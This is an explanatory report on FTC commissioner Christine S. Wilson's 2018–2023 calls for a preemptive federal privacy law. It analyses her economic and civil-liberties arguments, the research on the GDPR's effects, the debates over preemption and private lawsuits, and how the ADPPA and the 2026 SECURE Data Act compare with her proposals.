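# Christine S. Wilson's Calls for a Comprehensive Federal Privacy Law

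## Wilson, the FTC and the missing federal privacy law

The United States has no general law on what companies may do with personal data. Federal statutes cover certain kinds of data, such as medical records and information about children, and nearly half the states have passed broader laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles both consumer protection and competition, can also sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Christine S. Wilson, a Republican who was one of the FTC's five commissioners from 2018 to 2023, argued that this was not enough. She repeatedly asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law that would apply nationwide and preempt, or override, state laws.

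### A free-market commissioner

Wilson came to privacy from competition law. She clerked in the FTC's Bureau of Competition while studying law at Georgetown, and returned to the agency under President George W. Bush as chief of staff to its chairman, Tim Muris. She also practiced at Kirkland & Ellis and O'Melveny & Myers, and was a senior vice president at Delta Air Lines when President Trump nominated her. According to her FTC biography, she took office on September 26, 2018 and stepped down on March 31, 2023, about two and a half years before her term would have ended.

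Wilson was generally hostile to regulation. In *Free Markets, Regulation, and Legislation* (2020), a speech to the Free State Foundation, a think tank that promotes limited government, she traced her attachment to free markets to a 1984 trip behind the Iron Curtain. She gave two examples of regulation gone wrong. Congress had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect shippers from excessive railroad charges, but in several cases in the 1950s and 1960s the commission refused to let railroads cut their prices, in order to protect competing barges. The Civil Aeronautics Board typically kept new airlines off any route that one airline already served, and planes often flew less than 60 percent full. Wilson also praised Trump's order that agencies scrap two regulations for every new one, welcomed the repeal of the net neutrality rules for internet providers, and said that the FTC should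 drop more of its own rules.

Wilson's call for a sweeping new statute therefore surprised some observers, as she acknowledged in *Exploring Options*, a lecture at Duke University (Wilson, 2021). She said she had reached her view after reading case law, empirical studies and draft bills and talking to a wide range of interested parties. She was persuaded that the market was failing because consumers cannot weigh the costs and benefits of a product when they do not know what its maker does with their data.

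Wilson's deregulatory views lend her argument some weight, since it can't be attributed to a general liking for regulation. But her position departs from those views less than it first appears to, because a national law that replaces many state laws can also leave businesses with fewer rules to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology firms, also wants a national framework.

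### Sector laws and state laws

Each existing federal privacy law covers one sector. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health data held by medical providers and insurers. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) governs what online services may collect from children under 13. Other statutes cover credit reports, student records and the customer data of financial firms.

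Federal privacy law leaves gaps because protection depends on who holds the data. In her August testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Oral Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson, FTC*, Wilson (2020) pointed out that HIPAA covers sensitive health data when a doctor or pharmacist collects it, but not when an app or a wearable device does. For example, a heart-rate reading in a clinic's files has federal protection that it generally lacks on a fitness tracker.

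Without a comprehensive federal privacy law, states have passed their own, starting with the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. According to Solove's *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), these laws apply to companies anywhere that do business in the state or collect data about its residents, most try to spare small businesses, and all exempt data that HIPAA and similar federal statutes already cover. Louisiana's new law follows the usual model, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026). Residents can see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and can opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of some profiling (automated processing that evaluates people or predicts their behavior).

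As of November 13, 2026, 23 states have comprehensive privacy laws by CCIA's count. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed theirs in 2026. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, had already counted 24 in June. The difference is probably Florida. Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026), a vendor's directory, notes that some tallies leave the state out because its law has a revenue threshold of more than $1 billion. None of the four new laws is in force yet. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take effect on January 1, 2027, Alabama's on May 1, 2027 and Vermont's at the start of 2028.

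One of Wilson's reasons for wanting a federal law was to spare businesses from conflicting rules, so how much the state laws differ matters for her case. CCIA, whose members have to comply with them, stresses their varying definitions, exemptions and consent requirements. Byte Back and Solove both see more convergence than divergence. But the laws do differ, even in which companies they cover. From January 2027, Delaware's will apply to companies that handle the data of 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000. Louisiana's threshold is 75,000, and its law also covers any company with annual revenue above $25 million.

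In August 2020 Wilson warned senators about a "growing patchwork" of state and international rules. When she spoke at Duke a year later, only California, Virginia and Colorado had passed comprehensive laws, so her warning about the states was still mostly a forecast, but it has held up well. Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. The American Privacy Rights Act stalled in 2024, and its latest successor in the House, the Republican SECURE Data Act, had a subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026, which Roll Call covered in *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

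### What the FTC can do without a new law

The FTC has no general privacy statute to enforce, so it relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. The Congressional Research Service (2022) calls Section 5 the core of the agency's authority over data privacy and security. Section 5 covers most businesses, but not banks or common carriers such as telephone companies. Unlike a typical privacy statute, it doesn't list specific duties, such as what notice a company must give its users or when it must delete their data.

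The FTC usually enforces the general ban case by case, suing or settling with one company at a time without detailed rules in place beforehand. Each time, it has to show that the company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive, roughly, if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC Act sets a stricter test for unfairness: the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can therefore act much more easily against a company that sells its users' data after promising never to do so than against one that mentions the sale deep in a privacy policy.

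Penalties are another weak point. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, told senators in November 2018 that the FTC could not obtain civil penalties, the National Law Review reported. A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually ends up under an order and faces fines only if it breaks that order.

Wilson did not object to Section 5 in general. In the Free State Foundation speech, she preferred its "broad and flexible" principles to detailed federal rules for internet providers, and she also asked for a privacy statute.

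The FTC can also write binding rules by two routes. One, Section 18 rulemaking, lets it define particular practices as unfair or deceptive if it has reason to believe they are prevalent. The procedure is slow. The agency starts with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPR), which describes the problem and invites comments. It must then publish a proposed rule with an analysis of its costs and benefits, and hold an informal hearing if anyone asks for one, before it can issue a final rule. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) was an ANPR. One attraction of this route is that the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation of a final rule, as JD Supra's *FTC Launches Detailed Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Commercial surveillance, Data Security* explains.

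Rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is simpler. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. The FTC may use it for consumer protection only where Congress grants that authority, as it did in COPPA. In August 2020, Wilson asked for a privacy law that would include "narrow and targeted" APA rulemaking authority, so that the FTC could respond to new technology. But she said at Duke that rulemaking "is not always a model of efficiency", and cited a revision of the FTC's Contact Lens Rule that had taken five years.

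The FTC's telemarketing cases give some idea of what it can do with a clear rule backed by penalties. Between 2004 and late 2018, it brought 136 actions under the Do Not Call provisions of its Telemarketing Sales Rule. It collected more than $121 million from the 125 it had resolved, according to the Commission's testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-730*. In a further case, a federal court imposed a $280 million penalty on Dish Network.

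When Wilson served on the FTC, the president could not dismiss its commissioners at will. President Trump later fired Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he had the power to do so, as Techdirt (2026) reported. Wilson wanted the FTC to enforce the new privacy law, and the president now has far more control over how it would do so than when she made the proposal.

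### The record of her calls

In a footnote to the Duke lecture, Wilson listed earlier occasions when she had advocated federal privacy legislation. The main ones appear below, together with her two other 2020 texts and the August 2022 vote.

- November 27, 2018: testimony to a Senate Commerce subcommittee, two months after she took office.
- May 8, 2019: testimony to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee.
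- February 6, 2020: "A Defining Moment for Privacy", a speech at the Future of Privacy Forum.
- March 10, 2020: the Free State Foundation speech.
- May 13, 2020: "Coronavirus Demands a Privacy Law", an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal*.
- August 5, 2020: testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.
- April 20, 2021: a second appearance before the full Senate committee.
- July 28, 2021: a second appearance before the House subcommittee.
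- September 21, 2021: the Duke lecture.
- August 11, 2022: her dissent when the FTC voted to issue the ANPR.

The first entry, from November 2018, is the weakest. According to the National Law Review, Wilson used her own statement that month to highlight two priorities in health care, one of them the marketing of unproven treatments. She counted the occasion among her calls for a privacy law only later, so May 2019 may be a safer date for the start of her campaign.

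The cluster in 2020 is due in good part to the pandemic, which moved work and school online and led governments and companies to use personal data for contact tracing. Besides the entries above, Wilson published an essay on privacy and Covid-19 that April and gave another speech on the subject in early May. In June she told a Brookings Institution webinar that the need for a federal law was "greater now than it has been before", according to IAPP's *Luminaries say no time like the present for federal privacy legislation*.

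By the time of the Duke lecture, Wilson had moved from urging Congress to act to working on the disputes that were holding up a law. She and David Hoffman, a Duke professor, had spent months with students studying how other statutes handle preemption and individuals' right to sue. She still opposed more regulation in general, and said so at the start of a February 2022 interview at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about the need for a national privacy law, according to the National Law Review.

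The last entry belongs on the list, even though it was a vote against privacy rules, because Wilson had long held that such choices belonged to Congress and not to the FTC. The ANPR passed 3–2 on party lines (Gans and Hausknecht, 2022, *FTC Launches Commercial Surveillance Rulemaking*).

### After the FTC

Wilson, then the only Republican left on the commission, announced her resignation on February 14, 2023. She cited what she called the "disregard for the rule of law and due process" of Lina Khan, the FTC's Democratic chair, rather than privacy, according to Law360's *Republican FTC Member Wilson Resigning Over Khan Policy* (2023).

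She returned to private practice as a senior adviser in Washington at Freshfields, an international law firm (Freshfields, 2024), and now heads its US antitrust, competition and trade practice. Freshfields' profile *Christine Wilson* adds that after leaving the FTC she founded an organization that provides housing and support to survivors of human trafficking. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Commissioner Who Resigned in Protest Joins Freshfields* (2024) reports that the firm's clients include Alphabet, Google's parent company, which it was defending against the Justice Department's advertising technology lawsuit when she joined. She made all the calls listed above while in office, so that connection has no bearing on them, but it would be relevant to anything she said about data regulation afterwards.

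No statement by Wilson on privacy or AI from after March 2023 has been found, though she may well have made some. CES, the annual technology trade show, has listed her for a panel on AI policy called "What's AI Got to Do with It?", but its speaker page, *Christine Wilson*, does not record her remarks.

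## Her economic and civil liberties case for a law

Wilson set out her economic argument most fully in the March 2020 speech to the Free State Foundation. She started from the premise that competition protects buyers who know what they are buying. She said competition pushes sellers to describe their products truthfully and keep their promises, because unhappy customers can go elsewhere. Markets also work best when the costs and benefits of a product fall on the people who make it and buy it.

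She distinguished failures of these conditions from ordinary misconduct. The FTC alleged, for example, that AT&T sold unlimited data plans and then slowed some customers' service by nearly 90 percent. Suing the company is a sensible response to that, but a poor way to address a problem that affects almost every customer of almost every company.

She argued that data markets have two market failures. One is information asymmetry, meaning that companies know what data they collect and how they use it, while their customers mostly don't. The other is externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the sale. She concluded that a federal law was justified, but that it should correct the failure "in the most narrow and targeted manner possible", because a broader fix could disrupt parts of the market that work.

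Wilson cited plenty of research on information asymmetry but gave no example of an externality. Her Democratic colleague Slaughter had given one when the two appeared together five months earlier, objecting that Facebook collects data about people who don't use it, according to the Brookings Institution's transcript *The Role of the Federal Trade Commission in Privacy and Beyond* (2019). Those people lose privacy because of a service they never chose, and better disclosure to Facebook's users would not help them. Had Wilson developed the externality half of her argument, it would have pointed towards direct limits on companies.

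### The privacy paradox

People say they value privacy, yet they hand over personal data for small benefits. Commentators call this the privacy paradox, and some conclude that consumers don't care much about privacy, which would leave little for a law to fix.

Wilson argued that many people fail to act on their privacy preferences because they don't understand what companies do with their data, or because protecting it is so laborious that they give up. She noted that some mobile apps ask for more than 200 permissions, and that owners of smart speakers may have thousands of recordings to review and delete by hand. In an interview for MLex's *US FTC's Wilson on a privacy mission* (2020), she described giving up as a rational shortcut for people with jobs and families. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* makes the related argument that researchers are wrong to treat disclosure as proof that people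 don't value privacy.

As evidence of ignorance, Wilson cited a survey from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School, reported in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015). Interviewers telephoned 1,506 American adults who used the internet and asked whether it was true that a website with a privacy policy will not share a user's information with other sites or companies without permission. The statement is false, but 58 percent said it was true and another 7 percent didn't know. The response rate was only 10 percent, which the researchers call typical for such surveys, but *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) found the same misunderstanding in polls from 2003 to 2015.

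The 2015 survey also supports Wilson on resignation. Fifty-eight percent of respondents counted as resigned, meaning they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little. But people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned, and Turow and colleagues explicitly reject public ignorance as the reason people give up their data. This is a problem for Wilson, because informing consumers might leave many of them just as passive.

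Resignation isn't a complete explanation either. The interviewers described a supermarket that offers discounts in return for a record of everything a customer buys, and 43 percent of respondents said they would accept. Of those who accepted, 57 percent were resigned, about the same share as in the whole sample. Accepting such offers had essentially no correlation with resignation (−0.01) but a strong one with believing that such trades are fair (0.56). Some people seem to accept because they like the deal. But only 21 percent would accept if the store used their purchases to make assumptions about their family's health.

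### Informing consumers or binding companies

In the March 2020 speech, Wilson said a law could provide transparency "so that consumers can begin to make informed choices." Two months later, she told an online audience that a federal law should get rid of consent as the basis for using data and put the burden on businesses, according to PropertyCasualty360's *FTC commissioner outlines wishes for federal privacy law*. The reporter paraphrased her remark about consent but quoted her directly on wanting Congress to say that "businesses need to be accountable" for how they handle data.

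Wilson had held both views since at least October 2019, so this was not a change of mind. At Brookings she said she hoped that legislation would increase transparency. She also said that consumers could not possibly make all the necessary decisions, and that notice and choice, the practice of telling people about data use and letting them accept or refuse, had only limited uses. In the March speech she called for accountability, by which she meant measures such as risk assessments, written policies, staff training and internal enforcement. In August she again told senators that consumers needed clarity to choose.

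A law could both require disclosure and impose duties on companies. Customers might choose a phone after reading a short summary of each maker's practices, and the law would then govern what the maker did with their data. But the two remedies rest on different reasons. Information asymmetry alone supports disclosure, the narrowest remedy. Duties on companies make sense if people couldn't manage their data even when fully informed. That is plausible, since Turow and colleagues cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets online would take 25 days a year. But it is harder to reconcile with Wilson's statement to MLex that July that consumers are rational actors who can make choices in their own interest if they are informed.

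Accountability also doesn't specify what companies may not do. A firm could assess its risks, train its staff and still sell its users' locations. At Brookings, Slaughter offered a firmer test, that a company should collect only what its service reasonably needs. Under that test, a mapping app could collect its user's location but a flashlight app could not. Wilson did not dispute that limits on collection and use would be desirable, but she thought Congress should set them. Her April 2020 essay for the blog Truth on the Market, *Privacy in the Time of Covid-19*, came close to Slaughter's test by advising companies to share only the data needed for a stated goal.

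### Health data and the gaps between laws

Wilson's argument about gaps in existing law doesn't depend on any theory of how consumers behave. HIPAA applies to health plans, clearinghouses and providers who accept non-cash payments. It generally doesn't cover the maker of a health-tracking watch, and it may not even cover a doctor who takes only cash. A blood sugar reading is just as revealing to either of them as to a clinic that bills insurers.

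The watchmaker still has some federal obligations. The FTC enforces a Health Breach Notification Rule, and it can use Section 5 against a company that breaks its privacy promises. In one of its first privacy cases, it acted against the drugmaker Eli Lilly for disclosing the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for Prozac reminders. Neither the rule nor Section 5 helps much, though, if the watchmaker's policy openly allows it to share readings with advertisers.

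Wilson pointed out at Brookings that harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. She mentioned a customer whose purchases had revealed a pregnancy and whose parents then learned of it through advertisements. Adding health data to a list of sensitive categories would therefore not entirely close the gap. A law would have to cover what companies infer as well as what they collect.

Wilson argued that a federal privacy law would give businesses certainty. She believed that most companies want to obey the law but struggle to turn principles such as accountability into daily practice without clear rules, and that diverging state and foreign laws add to their costs. This is a good reason for a single clear law, but a weak law could provide certainty as well as a strong one.

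### The pandemic and the Fourth Amendment

Wilson drew a practical argument about trust from the Covid-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps work only if many people use them. She cited a *Washington Post* poll in which more than half of people whose smartphones could run such an app did not trust technology companies to keep infected users anonymous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Privacy Legislation More Crucial Than Ever* (2020), she said in June 2020 that people needed to know their data would be used only for public health. The poll is good evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show whether a privacy law would have changed anyone's mind.

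In her April essay, Wilson noted that epidemiologists were using location data from Facebook and other companies to tell state and local governments whether social distancing orders were working. They justified this by saying the apps' users had consented, but those users did not have a pandemic in mind when they agreed to the privacy policies.

Much of the essay is about governments. Poland, for instance, required people under quarantine to install an app that monitored them through selfies and GPS, and planned to store the data for six years. A consumer privacy law would not directly stop a government from doing this, but Wilson thought clear rules would help companies decide when to insist on a subpoena. She also went beyond economics, arguing that privacy is a right in itself in reply to the law professor Jane Bambauer, who had argued that it is only a means to other social goals.

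She had already worried at Brookings about the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches by the government. Courts applying it ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and Wilson cited *Katz v. United States* (1967) for this test. She reasoned that people who constantly surrender data to companies may come to accept that nothing is private. They would then lose their reasonable expectation of privacy, and with it their protection against searches. She hoped that a federal law with clear limits on data use would guide judges on what society still regards as private.

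The danger is real, but Wilson overstated it when she told senators that Fourth Amendment protections "are eviscerated" in this way. An expectation can be a prediction about what will happen or a belief about what one is entitled to, and people who predict surveillance may still object to it. Her own reply to the privacy paradox depends on that difference. In the Annenberg survey, 84 percent of respondents wanted control over what marketers learned about them, though most had accepted that they had little. The Supreme Court also has not treated routine data collection as the end of privacy. It limited warrantless tracking through GPS devices on cars in *Jones* and through cellphone data in *Carpenter*, as Truth on the Market notes.

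A more modest version of the argument is stronger. Wilson quoted Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who says that corporate surveillance automatically expands police surveillance. One reason is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to others. Police can't obtain records from a company that never collected them, so limits on collection would help regardless of what judges think about people's expectations of privacy. Disclosure alone could backfire by teaching more people to expect tracking. Wilson conceded to MLex that legislation would "probably not entirely" solve the Fourth Amendment problem.

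### The cost to competition

Wilson also warned that a privacy law could protect big companies from smaller rivals. Her example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union passed in April 2016 and began enforcing in May 2018. It gives people rights over their data, requires companies to audit how they use that data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue.

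She relied partly on an early version of a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, which compared investment in young European and American technology firms before and after the GDPR took effect. If the two would otherwise have moved in parallel, any relative drop in Europe afterwards is probably due to the law. The study used the investment databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS, which published the final version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. That version added a comparison with the rest of the world. European ventures made fewer deals and raised less money after May 2018, relative to both groups. The effect was largest for newer firms, data-related firms and those selling to consumers. It was much smaller in the two years between the law's passage and its enforcement.

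Wilson called this research preliminary in August 2020, and later work has mostly supported her. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of the economic literature, concluded that the GDPR hurt smaller firms more and increased concentration among data vendors. *Privacy & Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied that market by tracking which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Johnson also found that companies collected and used less personal data, a sign that the law had worked as intended.

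He warns that clean comparisons are hard to find. American firms that serve Europeans must also follow the GDPR, so the law affected part of the comparison group, and an unrelated shock to Europe's economy after May 2018 could look like an effect of the law. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, addressed the second problem by also comparing industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't. Funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms in the data-heavy European industries. This result covers only one kind of deal, but it makes a general European slump a less likely explanation.

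Lost investment is easier to measure in these studies than gains to consumers, and some of the lost ventures may have depended on practices a privacy law ought to discourage. The studies also raise a problem for Wilson's proposal. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using data under the GDPR, which also requires the kind of risk assessment she wanted from American companies. A large firm can spread the cost of these assessments over far more customers than a start-up can. Moving the burden from consumers to companies could therefore cause some of the harm to competition that she feared, unless Congress eased the duties for small or low-risk firms.

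## Preemption, enforcement and the bills in Congress

In her March 2020 speech to the Free State Foundation, Wilson listed what she wanted from a federal privacy law:

- The FTC should enforce it.
- The FTC should be able to seek civil penalties, as it can under COPPA, the children's privacy law.
- The FTC's jurisdiction should extend to non-profits and common carriers, which collect a lot of sensitive information.
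- The FTC should have narrow APA rulemaking authority.
- The law should preempt state laws.
- It should not include a private right of action, which would let individuals sue a company for breaking the law.

Wilson's proposals would give the FTC more power and the states and plaintiffs' lawyers less. She also wanted the law to focus on harm, as the FTC had done in its own privacy cases, where it alleged physical, financial and reputational injuries as well as unwanted intrusions.

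COPPA was Wilson's model for dividing the work between Congress and the FTC. Congress made the value judgment that a website aimed at children must get verifiable parental consent before collecting their personal data, and left the FTC to work out how a site could get it. Value judgments are harder to separate from mechanical details in a general privacy law. In her 2021 lecture at Duke, Wilson said FTC rules could also update "key definitions" over time. But if the FTC decided that a shopping history counts as sensitive data, thousands of retailers might need their customers' consent, and that decision looks more like a value judgment.

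### Three kinds of preemption

Congress can choose how much state law to displace. Suppose a new federal law lets the company behind a nationwide fitness app sell users' health data with their consent. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data altogether, according to *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026), which she gave to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group.

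- Under full preemption, federal law replaces all state law in the field. The company could ignore Maryland's ban and sell the data of Maryland users who had consented.
- Under conflict preemption, state law gives way only where it clashes with federal law. The company can obey both laws by not selling Maryland users' data, so the ban would probably survive. If Maryland instead told the company to keep records that federal law told it to delete, federal law would win.
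- Under a federal floor, Congress sets a minimum and states may be stricter. The company would need consent everywhere else and could not sell Maryland users' data at all.

Conflict preemption and a federal floor have the same result for this company. But a floor expressly protects stricter state laws, while conflict preemption leaves courts to decide whether a state law is compatible with the federal one.

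Wilson and David Hoffman's students at Duke studied the preemption clauses in ten federal statutes and the GDPR. They found that full preemption is rare. Congress more often sets a floor, as it did in HIPAA and the Clean Water Act. The Civil Rights Act uses conflict preemption.

### The case for one national standard

Wilson still argued for strong preemption. She wanted a federal law to give consumers baseline rights and businesses consistent standards, and a law that let states add stricter rules would provide only the rights. She also expected a patchwork of state laws to keep new firms out of the market, which would eventually hurt consumers.

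She also drew evidence from other industries, citing an article that reported Audi had kept its most advanced driver-assistance technology out of the United States because the rules were unclear. She pointed out that the GDPR lets each member state choose the age at which children can consent to online services. Nine had chosen 16, eight 13, six 14 and three 15. The European Commission found that such differences made it harder for businesses to work across borders.

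She took another argument from the law professor Patricia Bellia. If federal law sets only a minimum, the strictest state law can become the national standard in practice, because an online company may find it easier to apply one state's rules to everyone than to sort its users by state. Wilson thought this was already happening with California's law. California's legislature would then be making policy for people who can't vote in California, and she wanted Congress to make that policy instead.

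This is a good argument about who should decide, but it weakens her argument about cost. A company that follows California's law everywhere has one demanding set of rules to follow instead of dozens of conflicting ones. Companies bear the costs of a patchwork to the extent that they treat each state differently, but to that extent California is not governing the whole country.

Wilson conceded that a preemptive statute could become outdated, since Congress can only address the practices it knows about. FTC rulemaking would help, and so might a sunset clause, which would make Congress revisit the law. She also doubted that one statute could cover everything, so a federal law would have to accommodate some existing state laws. Her most important concession was that preemption might succeed only if the federal standards, rights and remedies were "robust enough". If they were, she thought stricter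 state laws should not be necessary.

EPIC draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Fitzgerald argues that a high federal standard would give states little reason to go further, so Congress needn't forbid them to. She lists eight federal privacy laws that she says leave states free to be stricter, and notes that no wave of state laws followed. One of them, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is a doubtful example because it has strong preemptive provisions, as Wilson mentioned in a footnote to her Duke remarks. Wilson also thought that narrower statutes were a poor guide, since online privacy affects almost every business with a website. Many states have passed privacy laws since then, but they had no general federal standard to build on, so their laws don't show whether states would go beyond a high one.

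### Lawsuits and a new privacy bureau

In 2020 Wilson opposed a private right of action. She wanted expert agencies and state attorneys general to set a consistent national policy, and thought private suits would let plaintiffs' lawyers set it instead.

By the time of the Duke lecture, Wilson had come to think that a yes-or-no debate about private suits was too narrow. She still said studies had shown that abusive class actions were costly for businesses and of little use to consumers. But she cited sources that were not neutral, a report from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute and an article on how to defend companies against class actions.

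Wilson now wanted Congress to start with the law's goals and then choose a mix of remedies to meet them. She took this approach from "Breaking the Privacy Gridlock", a 2021 article by James Dempsey and three colleagues, who argued that no single remedy is enough. Their example was the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which lets people sue over unwanted calls but also makes intermediaries liable, so that they refuse to do business with companies that break the law. Wilson also described several proposals for narrower private rights to sue. Some would allow suits only over highly sensitive data, and another would let people seek a court order but not damages.

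Wilson saw the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) as another reason to consider remedies other than private lawsuits. The Court held that the Constitution requires people to have a concrete injury to sue for damages in federal court, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. Someone whose deletion request a company ignored might struggle to show such an injury.

In February 2022, Wilson told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that she preferred a law with no private right of action and more money for the agencies enforcing it, according to the National Law Review. She accepted that private suits could help when agencies lacked resources. That August, in her dissent from the FTC's privacy rulemaking notice, she praised the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan bill that allowed some private suits, though she did not necessarily endorse that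 provision. She probably never came to like private suits, but she seems to have become willing to accept limited ones to get a federal law.

Her remarks on a new privacy bureau are harder to reconcile. Shortly before the Duke lecture, a House committee had proposed giving the FTC $1 billion over ten years for a bureau to handle privacy, data security, identity theft and data abuses. Wilson said that this kind of investment would put the FTC on a more equal footing with foreign data protection authorities. Ideally, she added, Congress would tie the money to a privacy law that limited the bureau's work. In the Chamber interview five months later, she again favored more funding. But she rejected the idea of a new privacy bureau, according to the National Law Review, which did not give her reasons. She may have changed her mind, or objected only to a bureau without a statute behind it.

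### From ADPPA to the SECURE Data Act

ADPPA came close to the bargain Wilson had described at Duke. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have let individuals seek injunctions (court orders to stop a practice) and compensation for actual losses, a compromise that Fitzgerald calls heavily negotiated. Maryland later modeled its data minimization rule on ADPPA's language, limiting companies to collecting what they reasonably need to provide the product or service a customer requests. EPIC disliked ADPPA's preemption clause but supported the bill because it thought most of the rules were stronger than existing state laws. ADPPA stalled in that Congress over the familiar disputes about preemption, consent and private suits, according to K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026).

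John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 21, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026), and its sponsors released it publicly the next day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* gives the most detailed account of its contents. The bill closely follows the usual state model and gives people the same basic rights over their data. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, and a parent's consent to process any data about a child under 16.

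The bill would apply to companies with more than $25 million in annual revenue that handle the data of at least 200,000 consumers a year. It would also apply to those that handle the data of at least 100,000 and earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling it.

People could opt out of profiling only where it feeds into a "solely automated" decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as one about a loan, a job or housing. For example, a loan applicant could opt out if a lender's software rejects applicants without any human involvement. But if an employee glances at each rejection before confirming it, the lender could argue that the decision is not solely automated. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that "the flimsiest human review" would be enough to escape the rule. EFF also objects to a clause that protects companies' use of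 personal data to develop or improve technology, because it could leave people unable to keep their data out of AI training.

The following table compares the two bills with what Wilson asked for.

| What Wilson wanted in 2020 | What the bills provide |
|---|---|
| FTC enforcement | Both bills rely on the FTC and state attorneys general. ADPPA also allowed for enforcement by state privacy agencies. |
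| Civil penalties | The SECURE Data Act treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, which opens the way to penalties for a first offense. The company would first get 45 days to fix the problem. |
| Jurisdiction over non-profits and common carriers | The SECURE Data Act covers common carriers but exempts non-profits. |
| Narrow APA rulemaking | The Future of Privacy Forum mentions no general rulemaking power for the FTC in its summary of the SECURE Data Act. |
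| Preemption | Both bills preempt state laws. The SECURE Data Act goes further, displacing any state law that "relates to" its provisions. |
| No private right of action | ADPPA allowed limited private suits. The SECURE Data Act allows none. |
| Accountability, including risk assessments | The SECURE Data Act requires no risk assessments. It presumes that companies are complying if they follow an approved code of conduct. |

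Lawyers differ slightly on non-profits. Mondaq's *SECURE Data Act* describes the exemption as limited and says it applies to certain organizations.

The SECURE Data Act therefore matches Wilson's position on preemption and lawsuits, the two issues that had held up earlier bills, but it does less for the rest of her program. Wilson wanted federal law to encourage risk assessments, which 19 of the 22 state laws that Fitzgerald counted in June require for some data processing.

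### The argument over the SECURE Data Act

Businesses make much the same case for the bill as Wilson made for preemption. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, argues that conflicting state laws raise costs and the risk of litigation, especially for small firms without legal departments. Crenshaw, who had interviewed Wilson in 2022, particularly likes the phrase "relates to" in the bill's preemption clause. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have preempted only state laws "covered by" its provisions. The Supreme Court has read similar wording to mean that federal rules displace state law only when they substantially take over its subject. Under that reading, Congress might have to match every state requirement to override it.

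Crenshaw says that a fragmented privacy landscape could cost the American economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. The head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce repeated both figures at the June hearing. They come from *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The report estimated how much 50 state laws would cost out-of-state companies over ten years. That is about $100 billion a year if every state passes its own law, and fewer than half have done so.

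The cost also depends on how much the laws differ. At the hearing, Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that wants the bill to advance, said 21 of the 22 state laws share the same core structure (Hendrix's transcript, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing on SECURE Data*, 2026). A company that complies with one has already done much of the work of complying with the next. Goodloe added that at least 30 amendments were starting to make the laws diverge, so the cost may grow. The patchwork is a burden, but the $1 trillion figure is a poor guide to its current size.

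Fitzgerald argues that weak federal rules combined with broad preemption would be worse than no federal law. She mainly objects to the bill's data minimization rule, which limits collection to what a company needs for the purposes it has disclosed. A flashlight app could therefore collect its users' locations if its privacy policy gave a purpose that required them. Connecticut's attorney general has called that state's similar rule an "exploitable standard". Crenshaw replies that stricter limits could interfere with useful work such as fraud prevention. That concern justifies exceptions for such work, but not letting companies choose their own limits.

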